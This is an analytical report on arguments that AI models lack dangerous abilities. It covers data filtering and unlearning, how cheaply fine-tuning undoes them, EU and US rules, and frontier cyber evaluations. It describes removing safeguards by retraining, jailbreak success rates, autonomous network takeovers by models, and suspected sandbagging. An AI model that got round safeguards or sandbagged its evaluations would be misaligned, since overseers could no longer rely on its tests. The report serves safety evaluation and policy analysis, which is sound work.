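*Data filtering* removes texts on a dangerous subject before a model can learn from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on filtered and unfiltered data. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, a weaker version used a second model to keep some harmless documents that the list alone would have removed. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

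The researchers tested the models on four-option questions from WMDP, the set on hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the model rate each answer separately, and in that format the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology, but they warned that removing so much data could have effects that standard tests miss.

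They then trained the filtered models further on biological text. The models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, throughout an attack of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This attack was large compared with earlier ones, but it used only about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training, which used 550 billion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats 10,000 steps as the most needed to restore the performance lost to filtering, and estimates that such a run costs about $50 in computing time if the attacker already has suitable data.

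The data may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and that collecting truly dangerous material could be harder. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who works alone, but it fails once somebody else publishes a restored model.

Supplied text can also make up for missing knowledge without any training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text might not need the model. This is more convincing for isolated facts than for a long project in which the user can't tell which facts matter. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, so the test shows that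 the models could find an answer in a text, but not that they could use the text to solve a hard laboratory problem.

#### Smaller pieces and larger models

An otherwise harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences, and a filter that judges whole documents has to keep or discard all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They couldn't train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

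The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power about thirtyfold. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, but no worse in other sciences or the humanities.

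The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, an encouraging sign that filtering may work on much larger models. After the same refusal training, the model trained without the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

#### Texts that the filter misses

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove useful ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a biological filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A stricter filter misses fewer hazardous documents but removes more useful ones.

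The missed material could matter more as models get better at learning from few examples. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps left in its training documents, even though its developers had selected English ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that a filter would rightly keep.

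Shilov and colleagues tried to make removal less sensitive to missed texts. They reserved part of the model for an unwanted subject and let texts labelled with that subject change only that part. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. Unlabelled texts on the same subject also tended to change mainly the reserved part, so this step removed much of what the model had learned from them. They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost performance took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slowed learning of other subjects by about 6 per cent.

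In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own removable module. When they labelled only half the training data, their model learned the unwanted subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training. This was better than the 85 per cent for a filtered model, but a model at the 60 per cent level is still far from unable to discuss a subject.

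Modules let a developer offer virology capabilities to approved researchers and withhold them from everyone else, without training a separate model for each group. A developer that deletes the virology module before publishing the weights can make an inability argument. If it only switches the module off for some customers, the ability still exists on its servers, so the developer has to make a control argument instead.

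### Unlearning after training

*Unlearning* is meant to remove an ability from a finished model without repeating the original training. One method, RMU, trains the model to respond to texts on the unwanted subject with random internal activity, while leaving its response to other texts largely unchanged. Another, *circuit breaking*, pushes the model's internal activity on harmful texts away from its usual pattern.

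These methods can lower test scores as much as filtering does. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, and slightly less when the models rated each answer separately. A developer who compared only these scores might conclude that both methods had removed the knowledge.

Further training can undo unlearning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that attackers could remove existing unlearning safeguards with a few steps of training, and presented a method meant to withstand hundreds. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model treated with RMU recovered its biology knowledge after 13 million tokens of training, a seventh of what recovery took with their own method. Roland and colleagues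 reversed most of the effect of a different unlearning method with about half a million tokens.

The advantage of filtering depends on how well the developer filters. Rathi and Radford found that restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many training tokens after filtering individual tokens as it did after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after filtering whole documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, not chosen to teach them about biological threats. The filtered models' scores on those questions did not improve, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The best explanation is that the model with circuit breaking had kept the knowledge and the new training disturbed whatever was suppressing it. Unlearning is therefore more like the damaged gene than the deleted one, and a low score after unlearning is weak support for an inability claim.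 A customer who adapts such a model for ordinary business could also restore the ability by accident.

Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering because it impaired answers even when the models could read the relevant summary. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. However, no combination withstood further training and supplied text together, whereas the highest level of intrinsic safety requires a circuit to withstand two faults at once.

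### Narrow models and biological sequences

A developer can also build a model for a single purpose. A model trained only to forecast the weather can't write a phishing email, because it was never trained on language and has no way to produce text. This inability is easy to check, but the developer gives up nearly everything that makes a general model useful.

Developers sometimes limit a model's scope for reasons other than safety. *GENERator* (2025) describes a model trained on the genomes of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Its developers left out viruses and bacteria because their genomes are organised differently, and they suggest adding viral sequences later through further training. A safety case that relied on this model's narrowness would have to address that possibility.

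Other developers exclude dangerous sequences on purpose. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, call filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice" for such models. According to Maiwald and colleagues, that study improved some of Evo 2's dangerous abilities through further training, but had no unfiltered version of the model for measuring how much filtering had reduced them.

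Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with protein models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the training data of some models and tested how well all the models predicted the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the unfiltered models' scores rose with model size, but the filtered models' scores rose only 36 per cent as much. On other proteins, the filtered models gained almost as much as the unfiltered ones. However, vaccine researchers and others who study viruses for legitimate reasons would lose the same ability as an attacker.

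The effect was also uneven across virus families. The largest models lost most of their performance on one family and did almost as well as before on some others. A claim that filtering had made the model bad at "viral proteins" would omit exceptions that might matter.

The lost ability was cheap to restore. Further training on the missing sequences brought the largest filtered model back to the level of the unfiltered one for $47 to $79 in computing time on the most expensive measure. Restoring smaller models cost less. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but that would be unlikely to deter someone interested in viruses. These figures exclude the cost of finding the sequences, but most of the relevant ones are public.

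*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a failure of data filtering in Evo 2 that required no further training of the model. Researchers used the model's internal activity to predict the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained without filtering. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, which discusses the same work, says harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers. The sequences that developers kept may have taught the model something about those they removed. A reviewer who checked only the training data and the model's ordinary output would miss that knowledge.

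GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It also warns that language models can help people undo it. An attacker who lacks the skill to retrain a biological model might soon get that skill from a language model, so the total cost of retraining may fall closer to the low cost of computing.

### Whether filtering gives a lasting inability

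The case for filtering training data is strongest when a harm depends on precise knowledge that appears in few documents. The developer then has a reason to expect the model to fail at the harmful task, and can test whether the knowledge is missing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that it fundamentally lacks a harmful ability. They present their work as progress towards inability arguments for models whose weights stay private. For models with published weights, they call filtering useful "but not unbreakable".

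Filtering is less likely to work for general skills. The water-utility company could remove descriptions of attacks on control systems, but its customers would still want a model that can program, find errors and secure a network, and the model could use the same skills to attack one. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does little to prevent toxic language or a willingness to obey harmful requests, because neither requires precise facts.

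Filtering could be either more or less durable in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover the lost capability, while Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse. The results may not conflict, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Even if the cost of recovery keeps rising with model size, it starts at less than $100, and the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had millions of dollars.

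By the strict definition, filtering alone doesn't make a published model incapable of harm, because we can realistically expect people to search the web or retrain a model for $50. A developer might still be able to defend a narrower claim, such as that someone with $1,000 and no biological training couldn't restore the missing knowledge within three months, using evidence about how hard the data are to find. That claim would no longer hold once someone published the data or a restored model.

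If the weights stay private, the developer can stop customers from retraining the model and can limit the texts and tools it uses. Filtering the training data then gives some protection against jailbreaks, because the model still lacks the information when a user gets past its refusals. But the inability claim then depends partly on the developer's restrictions, which makes it partly a control argument.

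To judge any of these claims, a reviewer needs to know what the developer removed, how much its filter missed, and how hard it was to restore the ability. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none specified precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says its developers removed duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual content, and left detection tailored to individual harms to future models. Such filtering may protect privacy, but it gives no reason to think that the model lacks knowledge about weapons.

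## How laws and codes treat a finding of inability

A developer who concludes that a model can't cause a harm may have to defend that conclusion to a regulator. The European Union has the strictest rules, and its officials can demand the evidence and test the model themselves. California and New York mainly require developers to publish how they assess risks. An international agreement that companies joined in Seoul in 2024 contains only voluntary commitments.

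### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the rules, includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They say they assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the limit within a few years, and they want a quick way for companies to contest the presumption. A company that contested it would be claiming that its model lacks the abilities of the leading ones, which is a broad claim of inability. If the company won, the extra duties would not apply.

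Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they meet these duties, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they have obeyed the law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

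For each of the four risks, the developer must define tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Every signatory therefore has to claim there is something dangerous its model can't yet do, however capable the model is. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, which works like an expiry date for the claim.

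Even if a model scores below a tier, the developer may go ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable after adding a safety margin. In setting the margin, the developer must consider uncertainties such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and "under-elicitation of model evaluations". It must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, so a developer whose earlier tests missed an ability should use a wider margin. The Code sets no minimum margin. The water-utility company could argue that the gap between one hour and two days is wide enough, but it would have to give reasons.

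The testing duties resemble the advice of METR and Redwood Research. Developers must minimise the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example through fine-tuning, better scaffolds and more computing power. At a minimum, their testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". This standard rises with the actor's resources, from modest for a data analyst with $1,000 to very high for a state. The tests must also use tools and scaffolds like those customers will probably use.

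Samwald and colleagues also say testers should have a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is. For most risks, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for testing. The Code's examples of sound practice include large enough samples and a calculation of statistical power.

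Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it closely resembles an assessed model or the developer searched early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the missing tests don't block the release, but the developer must treat them as an additional source of uncertainty, which weakens a finding of inability.

The Code's introduction allows less advanced methods where they can "conclusively" rule out a risk. This could save a developer from running an expensive trial on a plainly weak model. But if Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't establish an upper limit on capabilities, test results alone would never be conclusive.

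### Lighter duties for similar models

A developer can skip some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

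- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies, design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The developer still has to do its own assessment of the model and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. But it doesn't have to arrange outside tests for that risk or give independent researchers free access after release to look for it.

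Meeting these conditions does not show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the reference model may have that ability and be acceptable only with its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 before July 2025 with extra protections because it could not clearly rule out such an ability. If Anthropic used that model as a reference, an equally capable new model would need comparable protections.

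Like other comparisons with earlier models, the rule could let risk increase gradually, because the Code doesn't expressly stop a developer from using one qualifying model as the reference for the next. A mistake about the original reference model could also affect every model that depends on it. When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

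A separate security exemption frees a developer from the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable if the downloadable model is better at everything, since a thief would gain nothing, but a thief could combine the two models if the stolen one is better at even one step of an attack.

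### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. An open licence does not exempt a model that poses systemic risk. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period.

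The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission is building secure test environments so it won't have to rely only on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

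Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also spoke in October of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. More specific guidance would help, since "appropriate" margins and "state-of-the-art" elicitation leave much open to argument.

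These powers are useful only if there are people who can use them. In July 2025, the Code's lead drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They praised the existing staff but said that constant deadlines left nobody time to follow developments at the frontier. Officials who don't know about a new scaffold are unlikely to notice that a developer's tests left it out.

### The American state laws

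California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to the official summary on CalMatters, the largest developers must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" subjects such as the use of industry standards.

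The law requires the developer to describe its own "approaches", but doesn't specify how hard the developer must try to elicit dangerous abilities or how large a margin it must leave. The developer must put its framework into practice and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer with weak tests could describe them accurately, run them as described and truthfully report that its model failed them.

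The state also has few ways to find out if a developer breaks its own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The civil penalty is at most $1 million, according to BillTrack50. In 2024, the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

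New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also mainly about publication and reporting. Developers must publish their safety protocols and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. If the auditors only check whether a company followed its framework, they could approve a test that even a dangerous model could fail. To judge a claim of inability, they would have to ask whether a dangerous model would have passed the test.

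### The Seoul commitments

The idea that developers should set and publish their own thresholds is older than these laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. A company could keep both promises by finding that its model lacked the dangerous ability. But the companies chose their own thresholds and tests, and no regulator could fine them for breaking the promises.

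### One finding under each set of rules

Suppose the water-utility company has grown large enough for all these rules to cover it. Its new model can do tasks that take a professional an hour, still well below its two-day threshold. To sell the model in the EU under the Code, the company must send the AI Office a report that includes:

- a detailed justification for calling the risk acceptable, including its safety margin
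- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- all the relevant test results, with an explanation of how it elicited and scored the model's abilities and how people did on the same tests
- at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- the access and resources that its own testers and the outside evaluators had, with any available reports from the outsiders
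- its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, redacting only what national security laws require. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, but the company must still supply its justification without delay. It must also keep detailed records of its tests for at least ten years. The company publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

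The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its justification. This could be one of the conditions it listed, a serious incident with a similar model, a new tool, a larger computing budget or a better way of testing. For example, a developer that had tested with a small token budget would have had reason to re-examine its justification after AISI's results with larger budgets. If the company changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

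For its most capable models, the company must also update the report every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies, tools and access haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model for every risk.

In California, the company must publish its framework and post a report on its website before releasing a model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. A new model requires a new report, but the company's framework largely determines when it revisits a finding about an existing model. New York could learn from an incident report about an ability that the tests missed, and an auditor in Illinois might discover one. The Seoul commitments let the company decide when to reopen a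 finding.

### Who bears the cost of an ambiguous result

The decision is harder if the model completes tasks that take a professional a day and a half, just short of the threshold. Under the Code, the developer can't go ahead just because nobody has proved the model dangerous. Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that available data can't fully settle. But the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office has to find a reason to disagree. In California, an ambiguous result delays a release only if the developer's framework requires it.

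In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that a developer stop when a test reveals a dangerous ability, and not resume until it has a more principled argument for safety. They want the limits to be much more cautious than they would need to be if tests were reliable. They also expect companies to look for quick, incomplete fixes, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify stopping. A developer who makes that argument should be equally doubtful of a test that finds no dangerous ability.

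Holding back a harmless model out of caution hurts both the developer and its customers, including people who would have used the model for medical research or to defend networks. Small companies may be unable to afford long human trials. The Code makes some allowance for this by letting small companies submit less detailed reports and by matching the depth of an assessment to the risk.

Still, a developer loses sales when it delays a model, while the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Fines can make the developer lose more from a mistake, but only if they are large compared with what it gains by releasing early. A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of sales. If more testing would delay an important product by a month, the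 company might prefer to risk either fine, though a recall would be a stronger deterrent.

### The incentive to choose tests that a model fails

A company that benefits from a finding of inability has a reason to prefer tests on which its model does badly, as Goemans and colleagues warned. It could choose a format that doesn't suit the model, set the pass mark too high or stop improving the scaffold early. Each choice can look like an ordinary technical decision, and the staff may not realise they are favouring the company.

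Suppose apprentices score 50 per cent on each of two sets of exercises, while the model scores 70 per cent on the first set and 40 per cent on the second. In California, the company could write only the second set into its framework. Under the Code, it would have to report both results if it had run both sets. This could tempt the company to skip the first set, but it must use state-of-the-art tests and be able to justify its choice of methods to the AI Office. The random samples could also help officials notice if the model failed because of a bug or a badly worded instruction.

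The Code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including pay and other incentives that encourage unbiased assessments, and enough independence for the staff who make them. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch date would lack both. These are only examples, so a company could try to show a healthy culture in other ways.

Outside evaluators are a stronger check because they must be financially independent of the developer. The developer still chooses them, but it has to explain its choice. The exemption for similar models removes this check when it may be most useful. A model might match its reference on simple benchmarks because the developer tested it poorly, and an outside evaluator would be well placed to notice.

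Barnett and Thiergart's paper suggests an order of testing that would make this harder to hide. Outsiders would test the model first, with the same access as the developer. The developer would then run its own tests, and the outsiders would review them and follow up. If the outsiders had already got the model to complete a two-day exercise, the developer could hardly report that the model was limited to hour-long tasks.

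## Retiring the argument when capabilities reach the threshold

A company that profits from a finding that its models lack dangerous capabilities may keep making that claim for too long. To guard against this, it can decide while its models are still weak what evidence would lead it to drop the claim and what argument it would use instead.

### Signs that the argument is spent

One sign that it is time to retire the argument is that the model passes the developer's hardest tests. AISI measures cyber skills partly with a set of separate exercises, of which only six would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI reasonably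 keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, but a developer who cited the resulting time horizon as the most a model could do would be understating the model's capabilities.

Another sign is that the margin is smaller than the measurement error. If the water-utility company's model can do day-and-a-half tasks in testing, its true limit has to be only a third higher for it to have reached the two-day threshold already. A larger token budget alone raised AISI's results about sevenfold, so no such test is precise enough to show that this model is below the threshold.

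Real-world events can also contradict the claim. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack on Hugging Face, as High in cybersecurity but not Critical. The attack doesn't prove that rating wrong, because the agents worked as a large group and most were copies of another model. But it would have refuted a claim that OpenAI's models could not break into a working company. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, so a developer can't assume it will notice such evidence quickly.

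### Why the replacement must be ready first

An inability claim can fail with little notice. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI explains that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and less than four weeks later it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

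OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as High. Even so, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it did not restart its large training run until 28 August. A developer that had relied on inability alone would have had no safeguards to build on, so it would have faced a longer delay and a stronger temptation to keep claiming inability.

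The developer also needs the replacement well before release, because staff test and use a model inside the company first. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

New safeguards may not work properly at first. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull. If a developer turns on its safeguards while the inability claim still holds, a fault like this does little harm, because the model could not have given dangerous help.

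### How the cyber claim ended

In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", its 32-step, 20-hour simulated attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

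This result refuted any claim that leading models could not take over a small, weakly defended network once they had access to it. It did not rule out a similar claim about well-defended networks. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a better defence.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That alone is weak evidence of improvement, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Epoch AI attributes some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview's skill to testers using different versions.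 The water utility could have learned little about the second version from an inability finding for the first, although both had the same name.

A model that doesn't meet the condition about unknown flaws still reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In further expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

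On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. The company limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The inability claim still fails, because another team did succeed and the Critical level doesn't require a model to defeat every hardened target.

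Later evidence supports OpenAI's decision. On 1 December, AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much stronger defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the company's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI gave the models only the goal and planted no route to it, so the exercise resembles OpenAI's second condition for Critical. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, $1,000 would pay for five runs, though the user would first need access to the network.

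The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some of the Windows protections, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines first. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Although the centre did not think the result proved that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. That assessment is enough to defeat an inability claim, which needs good reason to believe that the models can't do this.

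### A higher threshold for biology and chemistry

For biological and chemical weapons, the companies no longer claim that their models fall below the lower capability threshold, but they still make that claim about a higher one. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as able to help people make known weapons but not novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, summarises the threshold for known weapons, CB-1, as concerning help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, so that a model reaches it only if it can substitute for scarce human expertise.

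OpenAI draws a similar line between its High and Critical levels. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the two levels. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi doubts that the model should be rated Critical in biology but is not confident, and worries that it may have sandbagged.

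The remaining claim, that a model can't help experts develop novel weapons, is harder to test than the one the companies gave up, that it can't help novices use known techniques. A developer can test the abandoned claim by recruiting novices. Testing the remaining one requires people at least as skilled as the experts in question, and a realistic trial might require them to design a new weapon. The developer also can no longer argue that the model lacks basic knowledge, because a model that can guide a novice through a known method clearly has it. The developer has to show that the model lacks something more advanced. Webull reports that in August Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

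gentic.news argues that this difficulty biases the result toward "not crossed", and recommends intermediate warning levels. But in an inability argument the burden of proof runs the other way, so thin evidence should count against the claim. Anthropic reduced the cost of a mistake by applying protections for both thresholds to Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only the one for known weapons.

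### When the threshold itself changes

A developer can also keep an inability claim by changing which capabilities the claim has to rule out. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped checks for dangerous cyber abilities and for help with radiological and nuclear weapons. The revision also replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic now decides what response is good enough, whereas the old policy required a particular set of protections once a model reached a threshold.

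Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, this "could result in a world that is less safe". According to hugobowne, the company also wanted to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on the overall risk. This makes some sense because Claude Opus 4.6 passed a fixed mark for automated research, although METR agreed that it could not fully automate the work.

Mowshowitz replies that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if the release matters enough. He suspects that Anthropic dropped the cyber checks because its models would have passed every test. That is a guess, but two months later Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack, and by his account Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold by then.

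OpenAI is also rewriting its framework. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company explains that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. It announced the rewrite eleven days after saying that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. But on 1 September it still judged Astra by the wording it had quoted on 7 August, and it restricted its own product as a result.

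The timing of a change doesn't prove that a company moved a threshold for its own convenience, because a threshold's faults often become obvious only when a model gets close to it. The changes have also gone in both directions. Anthropic's new threshold for automated research is probably easier to reach than full automation, while its reworded threshold for novel weapons is harder to reach than the old one. A company could address this suspicion by reporting each model's results against both the old and new thresholds, and by asking outsiders to approve any relaxation before the tests begin. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not used it.

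### What the replacements must prove

A developer who relies on safeguards against misuse has to show that attackers can't get dangerous help from a model that is able to give it. This includes showing that attackers with the stated skill and budget could neither get round the safeguards nor steal the weights. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried twenty times would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one answer. OpenAI therefore adds filters and stricter limits for risky accounts, and it needs evidence that requests which get past one layer will usually fail at the next.

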